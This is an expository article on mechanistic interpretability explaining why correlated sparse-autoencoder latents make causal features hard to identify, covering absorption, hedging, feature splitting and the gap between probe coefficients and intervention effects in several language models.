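# Recovering causal features in interpretability when candidate features are highly correlated

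## Candidate features in a language model and why they are correlated

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of the quantities it computes between input and output. Much of the work is picking out the few quantities that matter for one behaviour from a very long list that might produce it, using recordings from a limited number of prompts. This is hard largely because the quantities are correlated with one another.

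In a spelling experiment from *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, prompts ending in a phrase like "dog has the first letter:". For each prompt, they took the logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) of the correct letter and subtracted the mean logit of the incorrect letters. The question is which of the model's internal computations raise or lower this difference.

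A language model has many candidate features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) works with 425,984 candidates of a single type, spread over 26 layers. Only candidates whose value differs between an input and a corrupted copy of it get a nonzero score, which still leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 per example. Suppose all 425,984 candidates were roughly normally distributed and independent of the outcome and of each other. In a study with 200 prompts, the strongest sample correlation between a candidate and the outcome would still be about one third by chance alone. Real candidates are correlated with each other, and this causes a different problem, which adding prompts does not remove.

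### Activations, latents and circuits

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token and every layer, it holds a vector of numbers called activations. One such vector, the residual stream, runs through the whole model, and each layer takes it as input and adds something to it. Attention heads add information from other token positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks work on each position separately and consist of neurons, each with a single activation. A candidate feature is any internal quantity that a researcher considers for selection, which can be a neuron or the output of an attention head.

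Neurons are awkward candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little.

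A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector $a$ with $d$ entries and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f$ is one latent. The encoder weights determine when the latent fires (takes a value above zero), and the matching column of the decoder is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat a$. There are usually many more latents than entries in $a$, and their number is the autoencoder's width. Training minimises

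$$\|a-\hat a\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|f\|_1,$$

a reconstruction error plus a price on activity, so that only a few latents fire on any one token. (Some variants, such as TopK, drop the price and simply keep the $k$ largest latents.) Both parts of this loss distort the latents when the underlying concepts are correlated, in different ways.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out a behaviour. The 425,984 candidates above are latents from 26 autoencoders, one per layer, with about 16,000 latents each. The circuits in that study are subsets of these latents.

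### Notation

There are $n$ prompts and $p$ candidates, and usually $p$ is far larger than $n$. $X_j$ is candidate $j$'s value across prompts, rescaled to mean zero and variance one, and $Y$ is the outcome, such as the logit difference. The correlation between candidates $j$ and $k$ is $\rho_{jk}$. The standard theory assumes a linear model,

$$Y = \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_p X_p + \varepsilon,$$

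with noise $\varepsilon$ that is uncorrelated with the candidates. The regression coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in $Y$ that goes with one unit of $X_j$ when all the other candidates stay fixed. The true set $S$ contains the candidates with $\beta_j \neq 0$.

Correlation matters because of one line of algebra. The covariance of a single candidate with the outcome, ignoring all the others, is

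$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_j, Y) = \beta_j + \sum_{k \neq j} \rho_{jk}\,\beta_k .$$

Dividing this covariance by the standard deviation of $Y$ gives the marginal correlation, which mixes the candidate's own coefficient with those of the other candidates. Suppose there are only two candidates, with $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\rho_{12} = 0.8$. Candidate 2 is a proxy feature: its coefficient is zero, but its covariance with the outcome is 0.8. If $\beta_2$ is instead $-1.25$, candidate 1 still has a coefficient of 1, but its covariance with the outcome is $1 - 0.8 \times 1.25 = 0$. Candidate 1 is now a hidden feature, and a procedure that evaluates candidates one at a time will probably discard it.

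A common method screens candidate features one at a time by marginal correlation, then fits a penalised regression to those that remain. The penalty, as in the lasso, sets many coefficients to zero. A candidate can therefore pass the screen and still get a zero coefficient, and a nonzero coefficient does not establish that changing the candidate inside the model would change the output. The effect of such an intervention cannot be determined from correlations alone.

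### Concepts that occur together

The most obvious source of correlation between features is that the properties they represent occur together in text. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", which is about tennis, names two players, concerns a championship match and describes an event in England. A model that represents all of these properties will represent them together on this headline and on many others like it.

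One concept often implies another. Researchers call the features for such a pair parent and child, because the parent fires whenever the child does. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 such pairs in one autoencoder with 131,072 latents, some of which form chains like "Music", "Jazz", "John Coltrane". They worked on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, so the count may not carry over to the layers of a model that generates text, but there is little reason to expect hierarchy to be rare there.

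A child feature that fires only when its parent fires can still be only mildly correlated with it. If the parent fires on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%, always within the parent's 25%, the correlation between their firing patterns is 0.40. Siblings under one parent tend to correlate negatively because their concepts can exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do.

### One signal at many layers

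The residual stream adds correlation unrelated to the text. Layers add to the stream and seldom erase what is already there, so later layers can usually still read what an early layer wrote. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues, in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared latents in adjacent layers and found that many pass through from the previous layer, while others are close to logical combinations of earlier latents. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) relies on earlier evidence that most residual-stream features change little across layers.

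This means that the candidates for selection include duplicates. According to an article on crosscoders in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, a feature that persists across many layers appears again at each one if researchers describe the layers separately, which makes the resulting circuit look more complicated than necessary. (A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once, partly to merge such copies.) A list of 425,984 latents from 26 layers may therefore contain far fewer distinct signals, with the same signal listed five or ten times.

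Features are duplicated across layers, but the copies are imperfect. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained a single autoencoder on the residual stream from every layer. Activation vectors at adjacent layers were similar, more so in larger models, but on any single token a latent was more likely to be active at just one layer. Crosscoders don't reliably merge the copies either. According to *fmxcoders*, only one or two layers effectively drive each latent of a standard crosscoder, even though its decoder weights are spread evenly over all of them. A researcher therefore can't assume that a latent at layer 12 and its counterpart at layer 13 are interchangeable.

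### Splitting

The remaining sources of correlation are in the autoencoder. In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a narrow autoencoder has several in a wider one, as when "math" splits into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L in an autoencoder at Gemma's first layer, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. They detect splits with a small classifier that takes only $k$ latents as input. If adding another latent raises its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall that equals 1 for a perfect classifier) by more than 0.03, the concept is probably spread over all $k+1$ latents.

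Splitting dilutes a concept's signal in a screen, though it can be harmless to a human reader, who may be happy to have both L latents. When a rare concept splits into $k$ equally common latents that never fire together, each has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the original concept, or 0.71 for two pieces, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten. If the model's behaviour depends on the general concept, every piece has a nonzero coefficient but looks weaker than the whole would. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that fragments into commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general, which may be what the model was using.

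Peng and colleagues dispute the usual view that wider autoencoders always split features into finer latents. About 70% of the directions in their autoencoders of width 4,096 had a close match in every larger one they trained, up to a width of 131,072. Their autoencoders recovered the general feature for words beginning with "a" less well as width increased, then better again at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller autoencoders as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that limiting active latents too tightly causes much of the splitting.

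### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent fails to fire in some of the cases it should cover, and a more specific latent fires instead. For example, one latent in the Gemma autoencoders fires on tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81 as a classifier for that property. It does not fire on the token "short", but a latent for the word "short" in its various spellings does. The second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

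Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent. Setting this latent to zero had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's spelling of "short". The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the test.

A toy model shows why correlated features can distort the latents a sparse autoencoder learns. An autoencoder with four latents is trained on sums of four true features with orthogonal directions. Feature 0 fires with probability 0.25 and the other three with probability 0.05 each. If the features fire independently, the autoencoder recovers all four. If feature 1 fires only when feature 0 does, the latent for feature 0 fires only when feature 0 is present without feature 1, and the latent for feature 1 learns the sum of both directions. The sparsity penalty favours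 this distorted solution because it still reconstructs the input perfectly, using one latent instead of two when both features are present.

This reverses the sign of the correlation. The true parent and child features from before have a correlation of 0.40, but the two latents never fire together, so their correlation is about $-0.11$. A researcher who looks only at the latents would conclude that the concepts mildly exclude each other, when in fact one implies the other.

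The paper reports absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders it tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. Its measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent dominates. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, adds a measure that covers partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents.

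### Hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few latents for all the features mixes correlated features into the latents it has. Using a narrower autoencoder to avoid absorption can therefore cause this mixing.

The smallest example has two true features and one latent. The parent $f_1$ fires with probability 0.25. The child $f_2$ fires with probability 0.2 when the parent does and never without it. Their directions are orthogonal unit vectors. Ideally, the latent would track the parent and ignore the child. After training, it points mostly along the parent but also partly along the child. In both the encoder and the decoder, its cosine similarity to the child is about a quarter of its cosine similarity to the parent.

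A short calculation gives nearly the same fraction. Suppose the latent uses one unit vector $\ell$ for both reading and writing, with no bias. The squared error on an activation $a$ is then $\|a\|^2 - (a\cdot\ell)^2$, so the best $\ell$ makes the average of $(a \cdot \ell)^2$ as large as possible. That makes it the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products,

$$\begin{pmatrix} P(f_1) & P(f_1, f_2) \\ P(f_1, f_2) & P(f_2) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix},$$

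and the components of that eigenvector stand in the ratio 1 to 0.236. The mixture is simply the best available answer to the reconstruction term. A higher price on activity does not help, because the child never fires alone and so including it never makes the latent fire more often.

When the dependence is weaker and the child feature can also fire without the parent, with probability 0.1, the latent mixes the two features if the sparsity penalty is low but not if it is high. When the two features are anti-correlated, the latent includes a negative component of the other feature, and the size of the penalty again makes no difference. In both cases, an autoencoder with two latents recovers both features exactly. Correlation short of strict hierarchy therefore doesn't prevent recovery in the toy model as long as the autoencoder is wide enough.

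Real autoencoders are almost certainly too narrow to avoid hedging. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding 64 new latents to a trained autoencoder, training it further, and checking how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell steeply as width rose from 128 to 65,536, but it never reached zero. Absorption gets worse with width, so no width eliminates both problems.

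### Four kinds of dependence

Candidate features can be correlated in several ways, which selection methods handle very differently. The simplest is pairwise correlation, a large $\rho_{jk}$ between two candidates, such as a latent and its near-copy in the next layer. A researcher can in principle find these pairs by computing every correlation, though 425,984 candidates make about 91 billion pairs.

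Correlation through a shared factor is harder to spot because each pair of latents may be only weakly correlated. If a prompt contains HTML, for example, hundreds of latents for tags, attributes and style sheets become more likely to fire. Suppose a thousand candidates share a factor and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Any one candidate explains 1% of another's variance, but all 999 others together explain nearly 10%. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds this kind of dependence into artificial data. It gives 16,384 features a correlation matrix generated by 25 common factors, then adds hierarchies and mutual exclusions.

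Candidates are exactly linearly dependent when one equals a weighted sum of others. For example, the residual stream after a layer is the stream before it plus the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP block, so along any fixed direction these four quantities satisfy an exact equation. Researchers commonly train autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of the same layer, and the latents approximately satisfy the same equation. Exact dependence also arises whenever $p$ exceeds $n$, since at most $n$ columns of $n$ numbers can be linearly independent. If $X_3 = X_1 + X_2$, then $Y = X_3$ and $Y = X_1 + X_2$ are equivalent, so the data cannot determine which candidates belong in $S$.

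Two components are functionally redundant if either can do the job when the other is missing. This is a property of the network, and it need not appear in the activations. Suppose the model answers correctly whenever component A or component B is active. A and B may fire independently, with zero correlation, yet on prompts where both are active, switching off either one leaves the answer correct. In what researchers call self-repair, a backup component takes over when the main one is disabled. Before that, the backup may stay constant on every prompt and so correlate with nothing. Conversely, two latents may have a correlation of 0.99 while the later layers use only one of them.

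### When the true feature is not among the candidates

The true set $S$ contains only columns of $X$. If the model uses a quantity that is not one of those columns, no screen, penalty or amount of data can add it to $S$.

Absorption loses less information than hedging. In the absorption toy model, the parent's firing pattern is still the sum of two latents, "parent without child" and "child", so an outcome that depends only on the parent gets two nonzero coefficients instead of one. Prediction is perfect, but the selected set is too large, and one selected latent is labelled "short" although shortness has nothing to do with the behaviour. A parent like "starts with S" could have dozens of absorbing latents, each covering a few prompts and easy for a screen to miss. In the hedging toy model, the child cannot be written as a linear function of the one latent that exists. If the outcome depends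 on the child, the method can only select a latent that is mostly about the parent.

Artificial data give some idea of how often this happens, because the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders of width 4,096 on their 16,384 features and used each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. The best architecture reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.97 for the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained enough information to detect those features more accurately than the latents did. When features were more strongly correlated, the autoencoders explained a larger share of the variance but their F1 fell slightly, so a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that the candidates match the true features.

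*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much worse case. The autoencoders had the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct number active at a time (20). Three common types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A plain TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all of them in one of the test's settings, so the failure depends on architecture and data.

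Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but one can train an autoencoder on it twice and check whether the two lists of features match. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite overlaps as low as 30% between standard autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. With TopK autoencoders, they reach an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched directions. This is encouraging for the replication of selection results, but it is weaker evidence that the latents are the right ones, because two runs under the same reconstruction loss may well produce the same mixture of features.

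Peng and colleagues give the most hopeful account. They prove that, under suitable conditions, wider autoencoders recover more of the true features, starting with the most common, and that a wide enough autoencoder can recover both parent and child features. The basic theorem requires that, for any two features, each sometimes appears without the other. Highly correlated features can share one direction in a small autoencoder and separate in a larger one, but no autoencoder, however wide, can separate two features that always occur together in the data.

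## What makes a feature causal: association against intervention

Calling a candidate returned by a selection method "causal" could mean that it has a nonzero regression coefficient, that changing it changes the output, or that it belongs to a circuit researchers have already worked out. These definitions often pick out different features, and correlation between candidates is one of the main reasons.

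### Three targets

The regression set $S$ contains the candidates with nonzero coefficients in the linear model above. Whether a candidate is in $S$ depends on which other candidates are on the list. If the network uses latent A but the list contains only its correlated neighbour B, then B gets a nonzero coefficient, which becomes zero once A is added.

The intervention set contains the candidates that alter the output when changed, so its definition must specify the type of change. Zero-ablation sets a latent to zero, mean-ablation sets it to its average value, and steering adds a fixed multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation. Zero-ablating a latent that isn't firing has no effect, but steering along its direction may change the output a lot. The set also depends on the prompts, the token positions and the choice of output.

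Researchers have identified circuits for only a few behaviours. A standard example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model. Given "When Mary and Tom went to the museum, Tom gave a letter to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers found the attention heads responsible by activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with different names, copied in one head's activation from the original prompt, and measured how much of the original logit difference this restored.

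Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, repeated this on 30 pairs of prompts. Head 9 at layer 9 recovered 1.02 of the gap on its own, compared with 0.32 for head 6 at layer 9 and 0.11 for head 0 at layer 10. Restoring head 7 at layer 10 made the answer worse, with a recovery of −0.54, even though that head is part of the published circuit.

Some simple cases in which the targets come apart:

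| Candidate | Regression coefficient | Effect of zero-ablating it alone | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent that later layers ignore, correlated with a used latent missing from the list | nonzero | none | no |
| Latent that later layers need, with the same value on every prompt | zero | nonzero | yes |
| Backup head, idle until the main head fails | zero | none | yes |

The known circuits are more useful for checking observational methods than intervention methods. They were found by patching, which is an intervention, so they are not an independent check on intervention methods.

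### Two coordinates that always agree

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example of the conflict between regression and intervention. The activation has two coordinates that are always equal, $H = (X, X)$, and the model's output is the second one, $F(x_1, x_2) = x_2$.

A linear probe (here, a regression of the output on a single feature) fitted to the first coordinate has slope $\mathrm{Cov}(X, X)/\mathrm{Var}(X) = 1$, so it predicts that adding 1 to that coordinate will raise the output by 1. But after this edit, the activation is $(X+1, X)$ and the output is still $X$, so the actual effect is 0.

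Putting both coordinates into the regression doesn't show which one is causal, because $x_1$, $x_2$ and their average all fit the data perfectly. Preferring sparse solutions doesn't help, since $x_1$ alone is as sparse as $x_2$ alone. Adding more prompts doesn't help either if the two coordinates are still equal on all of them.

If the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.99 instead of 1, a regression on both gives the correct coefficients of 0 and 1 with enough data, but it needs about 50 times as many prompts as it would with uncorrelated coordinates to reach the same precision. A probe on the first coordinate alone still has a slope of 0.99, no matter how many prompts there are.

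### What observed activations leave open

Guo and colleagues turn the example into a general result. Let $H$ be the activations at one layer, across all token positions after the first, and let $F(H)$ be the output that the rest of the model computes from them. An intervention replaces $H$ with $H + \Delta(H)$, where the edit $\Delta$ may depend on the prompt. Its attribution is the first-order effect, averaged over prompts:

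$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

Let $V$ be the span of the differences between observed activations. In the example above, $V$ is the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$. If the average edit $\bar u$ does not lie in $V$, the observed activations and outputs are compatible with every value of $\tau$, positive or negative.

The proof constructs a second model that no observation can distinguish from the first. Take any direction $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any observed activation $x_1$, and define

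$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1).$$

For every observed activation $x$, the difference $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and both functions give the same output. Every correlation, rank test and regression coefficient is therefore the same. But the gradient of $F_\zeta$ is $\nabla F + \zeta$, which changes the attribution by $\bar u^\top \zeta$. If $\bar u$ has any component outside $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to produce any attribution. The effect of the full edit also changes by $\bar u^\top \zeta$, as its first-order part does.

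For the two agreeing coordinates, $\zeta = (1, -1)$ turns $F = x_2$ into $F_\zeta = x_1$. The data stay the same, but the effect of editing the first coordinate changes from 0 to 1.

This holds if we allow any smooth function, or at least a class of functions closed under adding a linear term. Stronger assumptions can rule out the alternatives. The regression theory assumes that the output is linear in the candidates and that few coefficients are nonzero, and under further conditions only one set of coefficients then fits. Someone with access to the weights doesn't need these assumptions, because they can compute the gradient directly.

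How much the result matters in practice also depends on the number of prompts. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a typical steering edit has more than 99.9% of its length outside the span of the observed differences. But they compare at most eleven prompts at a time, so the differences span at most ten of many thousands of dimensions, and almost any direction would fall outside that span. A large and varied set of prompts could in principle cover far more, but not directions that never vary, such as those at positions in a fixed template before the first word that changes.

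### Decomposing the gap

A probe can misestimate the effect even when the data constrain it. Guo and colleagues split the probe's error into three terms that sum exactly to the total.

Let $q$ be the latent's score at the final token, meaning the projection of the activation there onto the latent's decoder direction. The probe's slope is $b = \mathrm{Cov}(q, Y)/\mathrm{Var}(q)$. If the intervention changes $q$ by $\delta$ on average, the probe predicts a change in the output of $\pi = \delta b$. Let $\gamma = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F(H)]$ be the average gradient, and let

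$$v = \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H, q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)}$$

be the change in the whole activation that usually accompanies a change of $\delta$ in the score on natural prompts. Then

$$\pi - \tau = \underbrace{(\pi - v^\top\gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u)^\top \gamma}_{\text{omitted-variable term}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(H) - \bar u)^\top(\nabla F(H) - \gamma)\big]}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}.$$

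Correlation between features affects the error through the omitted-variable term. On natural prompts, when one feature goes up, everything correlated with it tends to go up too. The vector $v$ includes all of these changes, whereas the edit $\bar u$ changes only what the researcher chose to change. In the two-coordinate example, $v = (1, 1)$, $\bar u = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma = (0, 1)$, so the term equals 1 and accounts for the whole error.

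In the linear model with standardised candidates, the omitted-variable term for a unit edit of candidate $j$ is $\sum_{k \neq j} \rho_{jk}\beta_k$, which is also the difference between the candidate's covariance with the outcome and its own coefficient. A candidate is a proxy feature if this term makes up its entire probe slope, and a hidden feature if the term cancels its true effect.

The Stein residual comes from curvature: the probe fits one slope across prompts, which can differ from the average slope at the prompts. It is zero if $F$ is linear or if the activations follow a nondegenerate Gaussian distribution. The edit-gradient covariance appears when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. It is zero for steering, where every prompt gets the same edit, but often not for ablation, where the edit is large on prompts where the latent fires strongly. Guo and colleagues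 give an example of each:

| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally likely | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual |
| $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | omitted-variable term |
| 0 or 2, equally likely | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | edit-gradient covariance |

The last row also shows a weakness of the attribution. Setting the activation to 0 lowers the output by 1 when the activation was 2 and changes nothing otherwise, so the actual average effect is −0.5. The probe is exactly right, but the attribution is off by a factor of two because it describes an infinitesimal change in the direction of the edit, while an ablation makes the full edit.

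### How large the gap is in language models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one residual-stream autoencoder at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving the last letter of a word, indirect object identification and two-digit subtraction. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and another 1,755 to measure effects. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task.

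Prompts were compared only within groups that share a task, a correct answer and a length in tokens. A probe fitted to a whole task would instead mostly pick up differences in answer and length. Differences between groups accounted for a median of 63% to 82% of such a probe's coefficient.

The candidates came from FDFI, an existing feature-importance test for correlated inputs, which gave 756 usable pairs of a latent and a task. The attribution of a unit steering edit was a median of 4.6% of the probe coefficient on GPT-2, 3.2% on Gemma 2 2B, 2.8% on Gemma 2 9B and 3.2% on Llama. The omitted-variable term was typically 41% to 59% as large as the coefficient, and the Stein residual was typically 58% to 92% as large. Correlation between features is therefore a large part of the problem, though curvature was a somewhat larger part on every model.

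The selected latents were correlated with the rest of the activation. Guo and colleagues computed an approximate lower bound on each score's variance inflation factor, which measures how much correlation with other variables inflates the variance of a coefficient. The median of these bounds was between 78 and 142, which corresponds to the other directions predicting about 99% of the variance in the score.

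They also refitted the probe with the same latent's scores at up to twelve other token positions as extra variables. The coefficient at the final position changed sign for 108 of 361 pairs. The attribution stayed the same, since adding variables to the probe does not change the model being probed.

A noisy coefficient could look much larger than the attribution even if the true values were equal. Guo and colleagues simulated this case 20,000 times, and in every model every simulated median ratio was above the observed one, so noise explains only part of the gap. On Gemma 2 9B, noise alone would have produced a median ratio of 6.7%, against the observed 2.8%. The coefficient and the attribution also disagree in sign less often than the raw counts suggest. Among the 141 pairs in which both were clearly nonzero, 27 had opposite signs.

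#### Steering

Guo and colleagues next tested whether the attribution predicts the effect of editing the model. For each task, they steered each of the ten latents with the largest probe coefficients by a quarter of a standard deviation of its score. The attribution was closer to the measured response than the coefficient was for all 380 pairs, and the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

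The attribution's good performance here is unsurprising, because a smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough step, and these steps changed the answer's probability by a median of less than 0.1%. Larger steps are more informative. For the latents that FDFI selected, steering by the latent's maximum observed activation still gave a response with the predicted sign for 95% to 98% of pairs, but the attribution was off by more than half its size for 4% to 24%. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65% to 74%.

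#### Ablation

Among zero-ablations of single latents that had an effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 92% of cases on GPT-2, 91% on Gemma 2 2B, 93% on Gemma 2 9B and 97% on Llama. The probe predicted it correctly in 21%, 22%, 17% and 35% of cases, respectively.

The probe gets the sign right less often than guessing would, mostly because of how zeros are counted. The probe uses only the score at the final token. If a latent fires only at earlier tokens, the probe predicts exactly zero change, and Guo and colleagues count a zero as a wrong sign. In roughly 30% to 37% of the selected pairs on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe's prediction was zero or negligible while the attribution was not.

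A fairer probe uses a latent's average over all prompt positions as its input. With this input, the edit left the prediction unchanged for at most 2% of pairs. The averaged probes still typically overstated the attribution by a factor of 3 to 18, and they differed from it in sign for 16% to 54% of pairs. The 17–35% figure therefore exaggerates the advantage of gradients over probes in general, but the advantage is still large.

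#### Which latents one would pick

The two kinds of evidence also lead to different choices of latent. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zero-ablating the latent that FDFI ranks first for this task raises that probability to 0.353. Zero-ablating the latent ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, even though that edit is only a quarter as large.

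Guo and colleagues picked this single example after seeing the overall results. For a more systematic comparison, they counted how often each score's top-ranked latent was also the one with the largest response to steering at its maximum activation. Across 28 combinations of model and task, this was true for the attribution in 16, FDFI in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1. About 3.3 would be expected by chance.

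They also ablated sets of up to ten latents on prompts that had not been used to choose them. In all 28 combinations, the sets with the largest total attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient. This comparison somewhat favours attribution, since the attribution sets maximise an estimate of the effect that the test measures. The attribution sets also had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the difference was not statistically clear after allowing for variation between tasks.

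Guo and colleagues fixed the analyses of coefficient size, small-step steering and single-latent ablation in advance. The larger steps, the averaged probes, the rankings and the set ablations are post hoc. The evidence is also limited to one layer per model, and Llama contributes just 23 of the 756 pairs. However, the size of the gap doesn't seem specific to one autoencoder, because a second one at the same layer gave a similar result on the three models where a suitable one existed.

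These probes use one latent at a time, which is their most important limit as evidence about selection by penalised regression. A regression on many latents at once would remove some of the omitted-variable term, but the experiments don't measure how much.

### Selectivity and effect in GPT-2

Munigety's study, which also repeated the patching of the GPT-2 circuit, compares a different observational score with ablation. He trained a small autoencoder with 1,024 latents on layer 9 activations, using 2,000 indirect-object prompts, and looked for latents specific to one name. A latent's selectivity is its mean activation when the name is the indirect object (the right answer) divided by its mean activation when the same name is the subject.

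The ten latents he examined all fired reliably, with selectivity ratios from 5 to 322. Ablating each one lowered the logit difference on prompts with its name by 0.30 to 1.16. The correlation between selectivity and the size of this drop was −0.56. The two most selective latents, for the names Sid and Eve, had the two smallest effects.

Ten latents are too few to establish a negative relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, and without Sid and Eve the correlation is only about −0.24. All ten were near the top of the selectivity ranking, so the result provides little evidence about whether selectivity separates useful latents from the other thousand. It does suggest that, among latents that pass a strict observational filter, selectivity rank is a poor predictor of their effects.

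Latents can belong to the intervention set even though the behaviour doesn't depend on them. Ablating fifteen name latents from that set at once reduced the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. Whether a latent belongs to the set can also change with the prompt's wording, even when its activity barely changes. When the prompts were reworded (for example, to "it was Tom who handed a letter to"), the latents fired almost as strongly as before, but the average effect of ablation fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits.

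### Observation as a source of candidates

Activations are still useful for finding candidate features. Guo and colleagues recommend discovery scores for that step and interventions for testing claims about what an edit will do.

Observation is useful because an attribution doesn't indicate what a latent represents. A latent might raise the probability of "Turkish" because it stands for Turkey, for languages or for something unrelated that happens to push in the same direction. To find out, someone has to look at the texts on which it fires. Saving compute is a weak reason to prefer observation when the weights are available, since one backward pass per prompt gives the gradients for every latent at once.

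Sometimes association is what one wants. Munigety tested his name latents as monitors, which only have to detect that the model is about to produce a given name. The latents separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, even on the reworded prompts where their ablation effects had halved. They would be much less dependable for steering or suppressing a behaviour.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) combines the two kinds of evidence. It starts with the tokens that a latent's decoder direction would promote if it acted directly on the output. The latent's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are among these promoted tokens. Its output score measures how much amplifying the latent on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") actually promotes those tokens in the model's output. Of 2,600 latents in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B, few scored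 high on both. High input scores were mostly in early layers and high output scores mostly in late ones.

Arad and colleagues then took 1,000 existing pairs of a concept and a latent from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and dropped the latents with output scores below 0.1. In their replication, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, which is about 1.9 times and 1.2 times the unfiltered score. They describe the improvement as twofold to threefold because they compare it with the lower scores AxBench originally reported. The smaller gain is still useful, since the filter needs only one extra forward pass per latent.

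Filtering of this kind can only remove candidates, so it can't bring back a hidden feature that the observational step has already discarded.

### Stating the assumptions

Any causal claim drawn from data needs identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data determine the causal quantity. Lin and Liu argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that interpretability researchers should state these assumptions, as economists are expected to. They want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

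Interventions also depend on assumptions. According to Lin and Liu, activation patching assumes that the patched components cover all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel pathways, and that the chosen metric captures the behaviour. Using autoencoders assumes, among other things, that the latents match the features the model uses and don't break down into simpler ones. In one of their examples, Makelov and colleagues patched what looked like the right direction for a feature and got the expected change in behaviour. They then got the same change by patching an orthogonal direction, so the first result had not shown that the feature's own direction was responsible.

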